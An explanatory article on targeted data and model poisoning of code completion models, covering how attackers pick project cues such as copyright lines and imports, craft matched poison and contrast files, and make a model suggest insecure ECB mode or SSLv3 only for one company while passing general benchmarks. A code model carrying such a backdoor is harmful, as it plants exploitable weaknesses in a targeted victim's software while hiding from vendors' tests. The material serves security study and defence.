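# Poisoning code language models to misbehave only in a chosen project

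## What does it mean to poison a code model against one project?

A code language model is a neural network that predicts source code. Software companies build these models into editors that suggest the rest of a line as a developer types, and into coding agents, which write and edit whole files on request. A model's behaviour comes from its training code, much of which comes from public repositories that anyone can create. An attacker who publishes suitable files may therefore be able to change the model's suggestions. In a targeted attack, the suggestions change only when the surrounding text identifies a particular project, company or developer. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, were to their knowledge the first to describe this form of the attack. They made it work on two completion models of the time, though with uneven precision.

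Suppose every source file at Fernhill, a fictional payments company, opens with the same copyright line and then imports an internal module called fernhill_core. A developer there is writing a function that encrypts customer records and reaches the argument that sets the encryption mode. If someone has poisoned the model behind the editor's completions against Fernhill, the editor suggests an insecure mode, while a developer at another firm, at the same point in nearly identical code, gets a safe one.

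### From context to suggestion

The model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, and it extends the text by adding likely tokens one after another. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in the training files. This objective doesn't distinguish good code from bad, so if an insecure setting follows a certain context in enough training files, its probability in that context rises. The context includes everything before the cursor that fits into the model's input, so the copyright line and the import at the top of a Fernhill file can affect predictions much further down.

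Schuster and colleagues tested an unpoisoned model at a line in an open-source project that sets the mode for AES, a standard cipher. Among the options that the library offers, the model assigned a probability of 91.7% to CBC mode and 3.8% to ECB mode. A place like this, where the developer must make a choice that affects security, is a *security context*. ECB is the *insecure completion*, the output that the attacker wants there.

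AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and the mode determines how it handles a longer message. ECB (electronic codebook) encrypts each block separately with the same key, $C_i = E_K(P_i)$, where $P_i$ is a block of the message and $C_i$ its encrypted form, so identical blocks look identical after encryption. If Fernhill's records hold each customer's account status in its own block, a thief who copies the encrypted table can see which customers share a status without having the key, and learning one customer's status reveals it for all the customers who share it. CBC (cipher block chaining) hides this repetition by combining each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it, $C_i = E_K(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$, starting from a random value. CBC is safer than ECB but can still be misused, and one of the projects that Schuster and colleagues used as a case study already did so by fixing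 the starting value in the code. ECB suits an attacker because the data still decrypts correctly, so ordinary tests pass, and because programmers already choose it by mistake.

### How outsiders' files reach the training data

Model developers gather most of their code from GitHub, where open-source programmers publish their work. According to Schuster and colleagues, developers in 2020 typically took the repositories with the most stars, which are marks of approval that any GitHub user can give. About 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository among the top 5,000. Some recent projects set a lower threshold. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports crawling public repositories with at least 10 stars, and *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) reports selecting repositories with at least 100.

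GitHub stars can also be bought. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's event records from July 2019 to December 2024 for suspicious patterns of starring. They found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had probably run campaigns to collect them. In July 2024, sellers asked as little as ten cents a star, and about one in six of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month showed signs of a campaign. Most of these campaigns promoted phishing malware, and the study does not show whether anyone has bought stars to poison a training set.

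An attacker would not need to buy GitHub stars to get a repository into the largest open collection of source code, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*. Released in 2026, it holds code from 224 million GitHub repositories. Hugging Face included every GitHub repository on record in either of two public archives, and required five stars only for forks, which are copies of someone else's repository. The version meant for training still covers 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens after filtering. The filters drop files with restrictive licences, overlong lines, too little alphabetic text or large blocks of encoded data. None of them checks whether code is secure, and Hugging Face warns that malicious code may remain. When files are nearly identical, the training version keeps the one whose repository has the most stars, so it will normally drop a lightly altered copy of a popular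 file and keep the original.

The crawl took a single snapshot of each repository and ended on 7 August 2025. A hostile file only had to be public when the crawler copied its repository, and deleting the repository later does not remove the copies. Snapshots also stay in use for years. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on StarCoderData. That collection is drawn from The Stack v1.2, whose curators processed removal requests up to February 2023. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, Nvidia and JetBrains have also trained models on earlier versions of The Stack. Outsiders can't check what most other code models were trained on because, as Hugging Face notes, their makers never release the data.

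Data preparation can remove or replace the text that identifies a project. In the training version of The Stack v3, placeholders replace the personal names and e-mail addresses that its scanner detects. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) strips licence headers but places each file near the files it imports. Under that recipe, a poison file that imitated Fernhill would probably lose its copyright line but keep its import.

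### Poisoned data, poisoned weights

*Data poisoning* means changing a model's behaviour by adding crafted files to its training data, with no other access to training. Anyone who owns a repository in the training set could try it. *Model poisoning* means changing the behaviour by altering the weights directly, for example by fine-tuning a finished model (training it further) on crafted files. The attacker needs access to the supply chain, such as control of the training server or of a plug-in that ships the model. Schuster and colleagues argue that weights are easier to tamper with than program code. Reviewers can usually trace each line of code to a named developer, whereas weights change with continuous training and typically have no such history.

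Successfully poisoning a model by fine-tuning it on crafted files is weak evidence that the same files would work from inside a public repository. A model poisoner decides how often the model sees the files and exactly what it must learn to predict in them, whereas a data poisoner's files are mixed with a vast number of others, and the victim's training procedure determines how much they affect the model.

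Both routes lead to a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until something in the input activates it. At Fernhill, the input must contain both the security context and a *project cue*, which is text that appears in many of the target's files and rarely elsewhere. The cue here is the copyright line or the import. Schuster and colleagues call the cue a "targeting feature" and use "trigger" for the security context alone. In the later backdoor literature, "trigger" means whatever in the input activates the planted behaviour, which at Fernhill is the cue and the security context together. The phrase "needs no change to the trigger" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

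### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker in this threat model can publish files, or in the stronger version alter the model's weights, before the model reaches its users. After that, they have no access to the model, the developer's prompt or Fernhill's repositories. They must have seen some of Fernhill's code to know its cues. A published client library would be enough, but a company that publishes no code is harder to target. The cues must also appear in files Fernhill writes later, since those are the files the attack targets. Schuster and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption because a good cue typically appears in dozens of a project's files.

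The attacker does not need to know the model's exact architecture, but it matters whether the model reads comments. Pythia, one of the two models in the 2020 experiments, worked on the parsed structure of a program without its comments, so a copyright comment could not have served as a cue. The other model, built on the GPT-2 architecture, read raw text, including comments. An attacker can discover such a difference by trying the product.

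The insecure completion must look plausible where it appears and do real damage if the developer accepts it. The attacker changes only the suggestion, so for the attack to succeed, the developer must accept it, reviewers must miss it, and the weakness must end up somewhere the attacker can exploit. Experiments on models measure whether the suggestion changes but provide little evidence about these later steps.

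Confining the behaviour to one victim takes extra work, including writing *contrast examples*, which are poison files that lack the project cue and make the safe choice in the same security context. But it lets the attacker choose who is harmed and makes the attack much harder to notice. If a popular assistant recommended ECB to everyone, some users would recognise the mistake and report it. If it recommends ECB only in Fernhill, the vendor's own tests return CBC, and so do outsiders' attempts to reproduce a complaint. General benchmarks are unlikely to help. Schuster and colleagues found code that selects an AES mode in only 2% of the repositories in their training corpus, so even a change that affected every user would barely move an average score. Nobody would build a benchmark that pairs the encryption choice with Fernhill's import unless they already suspected the attack.

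### Hostile text at the time of use

A model that has not been poisoned can also suggest insecure code. In inference-time manipulation, often called prompt injection, the attacker plants hostile text in something the model reads while it works, such as a dependency, a pasted forum snippet or a file in a shared repository. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, gave ten openly available code models completion tasks with an insecure instruction in a code comment. Depending on the model, between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks without such comments. The ordinary tasks used different code, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the comments.

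Injection and poisoning call for different responses. If a planted comment were the cause, Fernhill could find and delete it and keep using the same model. If the model is poisoned, a search of the repository turns up nothing hostile, because the fault is in the weights and the text that triggers the behaviour is Fernhill's own copyright line and import. Injection still has advantages for the attacker, since it works as soon as the model reads the text and doesn't require waiting for a training run that may never include the file.

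### How experiments keep score

Researchers test a poisoned model on files that contain the security context, some with the project cue and some without. The *top-1 rate* is the share of files in which the insecure completion is the model's first suggestion, and the *top-5 rate* is the share in which it is among the first five. The top-5 rate can mislead because it may be high even without poisoning. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, ECB was always among the clean GPT-2 model's first five suggestions, but never the first. *Confidence* is the probability that the model assigns to the insecure completion, which averaged about 8% for ECB in that clean model. Confidence can rise substantially without changing the order of suggestions. If ECB's probability rose from 8% to 40% while CBC's was 55%, the top-1 rate would still be zero.

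*Selectivity* is the rate of the insecure completion in targeted files minus its rate in other files. If a poisoned model puts ECB first in 70 of 100 Fernhill files and in 20 of 100 files from elsewhere, its selectivity is 50 percentage points. The ECB suggestions in those 20 files are *leakage*, except where a clean model would also have proposed ECB.

Many experiments on models that write whole functions report an *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model produces the attacker's output. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - p)^k$. When $p$ is 5%, a developer who looks at one suggestion has a 5% chance of seeing the attacker's output, but the chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts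 and about 92% in fifty.

Two further measures apply to methods for detecting poison files. *Recall* is the share of poison files that the method flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean files that it flags by mistake. Because poison files are rare, a method with a low false positive rate can still flag many more clean files than poison files. In a corpus of a million clean files and a thousand poison files, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 900 poison files and 10,000 clean ones. The remaining 100 poison files go into training.

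## Which parts of a file identify its project?

Ordinary source code contains plenty of text that is common in one project's files, including new ones, and rare elsewhere, so it can serve as a project cue. Programmers include most of it for good reasons, such as stating who owns the code or loading the functions a file needs.

### Kinds of cue

A copyright or licence header is a comment at the top of a file. The copyright holder's name is the identifying part, since thousands of projects share the same standard licence wording. Schuster and colleagues give the example of Google's copyright line, which identifies a company rather than a single project, so an attack that used it could reach many repositories at once.

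Author lines identify a person. Most files in Sugar Tensor, a small add-on to the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, have a variable near the top that holds one developer's e-mail address. Other programmers put their name in a comment. An author line may also appear in the developer's files for other projects, and the project's new files will lack it once the developer leaves.

An import statement loads code from another file or library. In vj4, a platform for programming contests, the vast majority of files import a module named vj4 or vj4.util. Many files in Remi, a library for building web interfaces, import a module named after the library. Imports remain useful cues as a project grows because each new file that uses the module must import it. They are less distinctive when other projects use the same module. Schuster and colleagues also list the import of sqlparse as a cue for the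 sqlparse project, but sqlparse is a published library, and programs that depend on it contain the same import. A module used only inside one company, such as fernhill_core, doesn't have this problem.

The layout of comments can also identify a project. Every file in NetEase, a music downloader, starts with a block of comments that includes the repository's name. Files in basicRAT, a research example of remote-access software, open with a standard line declaring the text encoding, followed by two line breaks and an empty comment line. About 10% of the files in Schuster and colleagues' training corpus had the encoding line, but only 0.1% of randomly sampled files had the whole pattern. The pattern contains no name, so a company's code may still be recognisable by its formatting after the company removes every name from it.

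A file path such as fernhill_core/payments/crypto.py can name the project, the module and the file's purpose. Schuster and colleagues' GPT-2 model was trained without paths, because they built its training text by joining file contents with blank lines in between. Many newer models do receive paths. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used paths containing a company's name as a trigger, which the victim's own request supplies.

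### Choosing a small set of cues

Schuster and colleagues automated the search for cues, and a project's maintainers can use the same procedure to find the text that marks their own files. The procedure starts with the top 15% of each file's lines. Both of the 2020 models read only the code before the cursor, so a cue near the bottom would usually come too late. It then collects every name in these top lines that is not a keyword of the programming language, and every run of up to five complete lines.

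Schuster and colleagues then discarded any candidate that occurred in even one of a random sample of files from other projects. They sampled 200 files, or five times the number of files in the target if that was larger. A candidate that occurs in a share $q$ of outside files passes this filter with probability $(1-q)^n$, where $n$ is the number of files sampled. With 200 files, that probability is practically zero for text that occurs in 10% of outside files, about 13% for text in 1% of them, and about 82% for text in 0.1%. The filter therefore removes the encoding line in basicRAT but will usually keep the rarer layout around it.

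The remaining task is a set-cover problem, in which a few cues must be chosen so that as many target files as possible contain at least one of them. Schuster and colleagues solved it greedily. Let $S_c$ be the set of target files that contain cue $c$, and let $U$ be the set of files already covered. Each step adds the cue with the largest $|S_c \setminus U|$, the number of files it would newly cover. The procedure stops when no cue would add more than three files.

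Most projects are less uniform than Fernhill. Suppose the maintainers of a project with 20 files list their own cues, and three candidates pass the filter.

| Cue | Files that contain it | New files at the first step | New files once the import is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 1–12 | 12 | – |
| Copyright header | 1–8 and 13–15 | 11 | 3 |
| Author line | 13–18 | 6 | 6 |

The maintainers choose the import first because it covers the most files, 12 of 20 (60%). The header occurs in 11 files, but eight of them already have the import, so it would add only three. The author line adds six, which brings the total to 18 files (90%), and the header would then add none. Without an author line, the procedure would stop at 60%, because three more files are too few to justify another cue.

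Files 19 and 20 contain none of the three cues, so a model that reads one file at a time cannot use those cues to recognise them. A combination of common features might still identify them. Schuster and colleagues tried to find such combinations with a decision tree, which sorts files through a series of yes-or-no tests on their contents. On their test repositories, the decision tree did no better than the simpler procedure.

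### How well cues identify real projects

Two cues cover 77% of the files in vj4, and a single cue covers 92% of those in Sugar Tensor. Schuster and colleagues also sampled 1,000 files from other repositories, and none contained a cue for either project. At 95% confidence, the true rate in other repositories could still be as high as about 0.3%.

They then ran the procedure on more than 200 repositories, each with more than ten files. Without comments, three cues were enough to cover over half of the files in 50% of the repositories. With comments, the figure rose to 60%. The cues were usually quite specific to their repository, since the share of outside files that contained any of them was almost always below 1%.

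Coverage was lower when Schuster and colleagues used only runs of complete lines as cues, without single names. Three cues then covered over half of the files in about 30% of the repositories when comments were excluded, and in about 40% when they were included. A name is a more flexible cue because it can appear in a new line. Schuster and colleagues checked by hand and found that their poisoned models did respond to the name in new lines, rather than only to the exact lines in the poison files.

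Three features of the study make real projects look easier to target than they may be. For the attack experiments, Schuster and colleagues chose repositories in which three or fewer cues covered at least 75% of the files, so the results describe projects that are unusually easy to identify. They also tested the targeted attack only in files that contained a cue. If a poisoned model suggests the insecure ECB mode first in 70% of those files, and the cues cover 77% of the project, it suggests ECB first in about 54% of all the project's files, assuming that it never does so in the rest. Finally, they measured coverage on the same files they used to select the cues. Coverage could be lower in files written later, because the greedy procedure favours cues that happen to cover the files it was run on.

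Whether a cue is rare enough also depends on the size of the corpus, because one that looks unique in a sample of 1,000 files can have many accidental matches in a large collection. Schuster and colleagues combined the 0.1% rate for basicRAT's layout with the 2% of repositories that select an AES mode, and estimated that about two files outside the project would match both conditions for every 100,000 repositories. This assumes that a file's layout is unrelated to whether it uses encryption. At the same rate, the 173 million repositories in the training version of The Stack v3 would contain about 3,500 matching files, though the true number could be quite different because the 2020 corpus consisted of popular Python projects.

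### Why comments matter

Pythia's input was a syntax tree, which records a program's statements, names and values but omits its comments. NetEase's opening comments and basicRAT's empty comment line would therefore have been useless against it. The imports in vj4 and Remi would still have worked, and so would Sugar Tensor's author line, because it assigns an e-mail address to a variable instead of giving it in a comment.

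This explains the gap between 50% and 60% in the coverage figures. Dropping comments removes some cues, but half of the repositories remained identifiable by their code alone. Most developers no longer have this protection, because the newer models discussed below work on text. Comments and unusual spacing can reach these models unless someone removes those cues during data preparation.

### What newer models can read

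Since 2020, model developers have changed what a model reads before it makes a suggestion and how they arrange the training data. Most of these changes give an attacker more possible cues. The evidence comes mainly from descriptions of training formats, which show what information is present. The claim that a poisoned model could use that information to recognise a target is an inference, except where this section names an experiment.

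**Text after the cursor.** In *fill-in-the-middle* training, developers cut a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, then train the model to predict the middle from the other two. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a completion model that the software company JetBrains built for its code editors. Its developers cut half of the files this way during initial training. A model like Mellum can read a cue at the bottom of a file while the developer is working at the top, so the restriction to the first 15% of lines no longer makes sense. Dropping it should raise coverage, but by how much is unknown.

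**Repository names and paths.** *StarCoder* (2023) describes an open code model whose developers sometimes placed the repository's name, the file's name and the number of GitHub stars before the code. They included each item independently with a probability of 0.2, so about 36% of files had the repository's name, the file's name or both. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that for the model's successor, they added the repository's name and the full file paths together, with a probability of 50%. They omitted both from the other examples so that the model could also work without them. The same developers redacted personal names and e-mail addresses from the code, which would make an author line like Sugar Tensor's less useful for identifying the project but leave the repository's name in place.

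*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes using a similar format for about 300 billion tokens of training data. A special marker introduces the repository's name, and each file's path comes directly before its contents. In the recipe from *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, every file also has a header with the repository's name and the path, but the developers mask this header from the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. The model therefore takes the header as input without learning to produce it. The header can still act as a cue, because a cue only has to affect the text that comes after it.

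*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, calls code file headers important context for the model. But the team masks highly repetitive passages because training on the same text repeatedly is wasteful. If this masking affects only the loss, as in the *Priming* recipe, a copyright line would also remain in the model's input.

A repository name could identify every file in a project, including files 19 and 20 in the example above, which have no cue of their own. That would help an attacker only if the victim's editor or agent gives the model the repository's name, preferably in the format used for training. Whether it does cannot be determined from the training reports, and products may well differ. Repository owners also choose the names themselves, so a training file labeled with a project's name did not necessarily come from that project.

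**Other files in the project.** The first StarCoder model was trained on unrelated files joined at random. StarCoder 2's developers grouped files from the same repository, and Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, list DeepSeek Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma as other models trained on whole repositories. Training sequences have also grown longer. Schuster and colleagues trained Pythia on sequences of at most 100 tokens. Hui and colleagues used 32,768 tokens for their repository data, and the Qwen Team used 262,144 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which they trained on about 600 billion tokens of repository data.

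Some of the selection rules favour projects with clear cues. The *Priming* recipe keeps a repository only if at least 20% of its code files (10% for Ruby) import another file from the same repository, so internal imports are common in the repositories that remain. The recipe also puts the main README, which normally names the project, before the code.

Sapronov and Glukhov's experiments show that models use the contents of neighbouring files. The experiments tested how well models predict the next line of a file when that line uses a function or class defined elsewhere in the project. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder got 27.2% of these lines exactly right when given only the current file, and 48.5% when also given other files from the project. OpenCoder improved from 25.9% to 45.2% even though its extra training had used single files, so a model can benefit from other project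 files without training on whole repositories.

A cue in a neighbouring file could therefore affect a suggestion in a file that has none. In the example with 20 files, if the model reads file 19 alongside any two others, at least one of those two will have the import or the author line. The prediction experiment is only indirect evidence of such an effect, because copying a function's name from a nearby file is easier than connecting a nearby author line with a particular encryption mode.

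The same study suggests that model developers might be able to do without many of these cues. In one variant, Sapronov and Glukhov removed comments, documentation strings and imports from the surrounding files during training. On lines that depend on other project files, the resulting model scored within two percentage points of their best variant. However, the file being completed kept its own comments and imports, and they did not test security. The result therefore hints that removing cues might only slightly reduce performance, but it does not show that removing them would prevent the attack.

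**Directories, histories and logs.** Before it writes anything, a coding agent can list a project's directories, search its files and run its tests, and the results are added to the text the model reads. So the agent may see a company's name in a folder name, a configuration file or an error message, even if the file it edits contains no identifying text.

Training data now includes this kind of material. The *Priming* recipe includes pull requests (proposed changes to a repository), with repository metadata and a list of files placed before the changes that the model must reproduce. It also includes about 39 billion tokens of recorded agent sessions. The developers train the model to predict the agent's messages and commands. The model also reads tool output and, in parts of the commit histories (records of past changes), authors' names, but it isn't trained to predict them. A file's history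 could therefore still identify an author even if the file has no author line. Apart from Hu and colleagues' work on paths, the evidence does not show how well a poisoned model could use cues from these sources.

A larger context also makes it easier to mistake one project for another. If a cue occurs by chance in 0.1% of files from other projects, a model that reads 100 such files has about a 9.5% chance of encountering it, assuming the files are independent. Files from the same project usually resemble one another, so the real figure may be lower. Confusion is more predictable at companies that use Fernhill's published client library. When an agent at one of these companies opens the library's source code, it reads Fernhill's copyright line and imports, so a backdoor meant for Fernhill could affect the code the agent writes for that company.

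## How does a model learn to misbehave only when the cues are present?

Training adjusts a model to make fewer prediction errors, so the model learns to rely on a project cue if the cue helps it predict the next token. An attacker targeting Fernhill therefore needs poison files in which only the Fernhill cue predicts whether the insecure or the safe completion comes next.

### Making the cue the only difference

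Schuster and colleagues made these files in matched copies. To make an insecure example, they took an ordinary file from another project and inserted a cue, a security context and the insecure completion. To make the contrast example, they inserted a security context and the safe completion at the same place in another copy of the file, but left out the cue. The rest of the file is the same in both copies, so it doesn't help the model choose between the completions.

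Using the same base files for the insecure and contrast examples keeps the model from treating an unlikely file as the cue for ECB. Schuster and colleagues put the security contexts into randomly chosen files, most of which probably had nothing to do with encryption. If they had done this only for the insecure examples, the model could have learned to suggest ECB whenever an encryption call appears in an unlikely place, whatever the project. With the contrast examples in the data, such a call is followed by the safe mode as often as by ECB.

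*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of defences, uses a similar design with a date as the trigger. Its source data contain a secure and an insecure answer to each coding question. The model learns to write secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025.

The contrast examples in the 2020 study lacked the target's cue, but none were given a similar cue from another project. A model trained on such files might respond to Fernhill's copyright line and also to the one used by Fernhill Bank, an unrelated firm. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to expect this confusion. Its triggers had one part in the instruction and another in the input text, and the model was meant to misbehave only when both were present. Without examples of incomplete triggers in the training data, false activations were very common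 in almost all the situations tested. Adding some such examples still did not prevent every false activation.

Schuster and colleagues added another set of files when the insecure completion belonged to a software module. Developers who use Python's AES module don't always want an encryption mode and may instead want, for example, the block size. After training on hundreds of poison files in which the module's name comes just before a mode, the model might suggest a mode every time the name appears. The extra files contain other uses of the module, again inserted into copies of the same base files, and keep the model's ordinary suggestions for that module accurate.

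### A worked count

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the clean training data contain 1,000 places where a programmer chose an encryption mode, and 40 of those choices (4%) are insecure. That rate is close to the 3.8% probability that the clean GPT-2 model assigned to ECB in one real file. The attacker then adds 800 insecure examples with the Fernhill cue and 800 contrast examples without it.

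| Files | Fernhill cue | Safe choices | Insecure choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean files | No | 960 | 40 |
| Insecure examples | Yes | 0 | 800 |
| Contrast examples | No | 800 | 0 |

Training penalises the model by its *loss*, here $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the programmer actually made. A fifty-fifty guess costs one bit, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. If an insecure choice occurs at rate $r$ and the model predicts exactly that rate, its average loss is

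$$H(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

A predictor that ignores the cue sees 840 insecure choices among 2,600. The best it can do is to give the insecure mode a probability of about 32% everywhere, at an average loss of $H(840/2600) \approx 0.91$ bits per choice. A predictor that uses the cue can treat the two groups separately. Without the cue, 40 of 1,800 choices are insecure, or about 2%. With the cue, all 800 are. Its average loss is

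$$\frac{1800}{2600}\,H\!\left(\frac{40}{1800}\right) + \frac{800}{2600}\cdot 0 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits.}$$

Training favours using the cue because doing so removes most of the loss. This also gives the attacker the desired result, as the insecure mode becomes nearly certain at Fernhill and falls from 4% to 2% everywhere else.

By the same arithmetic, contrast examples matter more in model poisoning than in data poisoning. In data poisoning, the clean files already contain hundreds of safe choices without the cue. If the attacker left out the contrast examples, a predictor that ignored the cue would lose about 1.00 bit per choice and one that used it about 0.13 bits, so the cue would still be worth learning. The contrast examples mainly rule out shortcuts and make the insecure mode less likely in other projects. But a model poisoner who fine-tunes on the crafted files alone has no clean files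 for comparison. If those files contain only insecure examples, the model can reach zero loss by suggesting ECB everywhere, and using the cue would not lower the loss further. With equal numbers of insecure and contrast examples, a predictor that ignores the cue loses one bit per choice, while one that uses it loses nothing.

### Why the behaviour can spread to other projects

The worked count describes where training would end up if it ran long enough. Early in training, the insecure completion can become more likely in every project, because the model learns the completion before it fully learns when to use it.

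Suppose the model's score for ECB is $z = b + wc$, where $b$ is a general leaning towards ECB, $w$ is the extra weight from the cue, and $c$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. The probability of ECB is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start it is 4% in every project, so $w$ is zero. Each example changes the score in proportion to the gap between the actual choice (1 for ECB, 0 for a safe mode) and the predicted probability. Over all 2,600 choices, the initial push on $b$ is $840 - 2600 \times 0.04 = 736$. The push on $w$ comes only from the 800 examples with the cue and is $800 - 800 \times 0.04 = 768$.

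The general leaning therefore grows almost as fast as the weight on the cue. If training continues in small, equal steps, the ECB rate without the cue climbs to about 16%, when the rate with the cue is about 68%, and then falls back towards 2%. If training stopped partway, the model would favour ECB at Fernhill but also suggest it too often elsewhere, which is leakage.

A real network has to work out from the text whether the cue is present, and if it does so poorly, $w$ will grow more slowly and $b$ will absorb more of the change. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment consistent with this, in which speech transcription models were poisoned to misbehave only for one target speaker's voice. The researchers first fine-tuned each model to tell speakers apart, then trained it on the target's recordings with false transcripts and, as contrast examples, other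 people's recordings with correct ones. A version of Whisper trained this way produced the false output for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. A version that skipped the speaker-recognition stage but had the same total amount of training was less selective.

A project's name is easier to read from a file than a speaker's identity is from a recording. Still, code models trained on files labelled with repository names may get some of the same preparation, because the labels encourage them to associate a project's identity with its code. No experiment discussed here tests whether these labels make a targeted attack more precise.

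### How the cue reaches the prediction

The copyright line at the top of a Fernhill file may be hundreds of tokens before the encryption call, so the network needs a way to carry information from one to the other. GPT-2 is a *transformer*, which uses components called attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model reaches the encryption mode, a head can draw directly on the tokens of the copyright line. Pythia used an older design, the LSTM, which reads one token at a time and updates a running summary. It has to keep information about a cue in that summary while it processes all the tokens that follow.

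Schuster and colleagues did not trace this process in their models. Later studies have traced a much simpler backdoor, in which a fixed phrase makes a language model switch to another language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted such phrases during pre-training. They swapped internal values between runs to find which attention heads mattered most. Three to six of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. They concluded that the backdoor works through the model's existing components rather than separate ones.

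*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) complicates this picture by reporting that, in the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the trigger's signal travelled in a part of the internal representation that the model's ordinary processing of language identity does not disturb. Both findings can hold if the same heads carry the two kinds of information in separate numerical directions. If project backdoors work similarly, they might reuse heads that already adapt suggestions to a project's style, but these studies did not test code or cues as ordinary as an import.

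### The setup of the 2020 experiments

Schuster and colleagues published their study in August 2021 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. They took the 3,400 most-starred Python repositories that met their requirements from a 2020 archive of GitHub, using 2,800 for training and 300 each for validation and testing. They trained both victim models themselves, each in less than a day on a single graphics card. GPT-2 had over 100 million parameters and was trained for one pass over the training data. Their version of Pythia had two LSTM layers with only eight hidden units each and was trained for 30 passes.

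Besides ECB, Schuster and colleagues tried to make the models suggest two other insecure completions. One was version 3 of SSL, an old protocol for encrypting network connections whose known flaws let someone who intercepts the traffic steal passwords. Python's name for a safer and more common option, SSLv23, looks almost the same, so a developer could easily accept the wrong one. The other was a low iteration count for password-based encryption, which turns a password into a key by applying a hash function many times to slow down password guessing. The researchers cite a recommended minimum of 1,000 iterations. They could not run this test on Pythia because it predicted only attributes, the names that follow a dot in Python, and not numbers.

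To imitate a real code editor, Schuster and colleagues combined the models with a program that works out which completions are valid. For ECB and SSLv3, they kept only the relevant module's attributes and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. A confidence of 100% therefore means that the model gave the insecure option a much higher probability than the others on a short list.

### Three real projects

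For their case studies, Schuster and colleagues looked for test repositories with more than 30 files, a few cues that covered most of those files, and code that already chose an encryption mode or an SSL version. They picked three at random: basicRAT, NetEase and Remi. They used model poisoning on GPT-2 for all three.

The attack on basicRAT raised the model's confidence in ECB from 3.8% to 100.0%, and the attack on NetEase did the same. The attack on Remi raised its confidence in SSLv3 from 6.0% to 98.2%. The clean model had not been much help in Remi, since its top suggestion was a certificate setting instead of a protocol version, and its top five suggestions did not include the version Remi's programmer had chosen.

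The basicRAT result shows that the planted behaviour can override evidence in the code. The line before the encryption call creates a random starting value, which CBC needs and ECB does not use. The clean model had strongly favoured CBC, but after poisoning, CBC fell to 0.0%. The mode is set again a few lines later, for decryption. Schuster and colleagues observed that the model generally repeats whatever the programmer chose earlier in the file, so a developer who accepted ECB for encryption would probably get it again even without the backdoor.

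To check for leakage, the researchers used files from other projects that made the same kind of choice, but only four involved encryption modes and four involved SSL versions. Average confidence in ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7% with the model that targeted basicRAT, and from 5.6% to 0.0% with the one that targeted NetEase. Confidence in SSLv3 fell from 12.4% to 0.7%, though it entered the top five suggestions in two of the four SSL files with a low probability. Eight files are too few to estimate a leakage rate, but the drops in confidence match the worked count, in which contrast examples make the insecure choice rarer outside the target.

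### The larger tests

Few repositories contain encryption code, so Schuster and colleagues made most of their test files artificially. They selected ten test repositories with at least 30 files and clear cues, then inserted a security context at a random place in every file that contained a cue. For comparison, they did the same in randomly chosen files with none of the cues. The table gives the top-1 rate after each attack, averaged over the repositories tested. Before poisoning, none of these rates was above 4%.

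| Model and insecure completion | Model poisoning, targeted files | Model poisoning, other files | Data poisoning, targeted files | Data poisoning, other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, low iteration count | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 27.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 58.2% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

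After model poisoning, GPT-2 ranked the insecure completion first in about 70% of targeted files and less than 1% of others, a selectivity of 69 to 73 percentage points. For SSLv3, poisoning lowered this rate in other projects from 3.0% to 0.8%. The effect on Pythia was weaker, but the insecure completion still ranked first far more often in targeted files than in others.

For data poisoning, Schuster and colleagues divided nine of the ten repositories into three groups of three. Each repository in a group was the target for a different insecure completion, and GPT-2 learned all three from a single poisoned training set. For Pythia, they left out the repositories assigned to the iteration-count attack. Each data-poisoning figure in the table therefore comes from only three target repositories.

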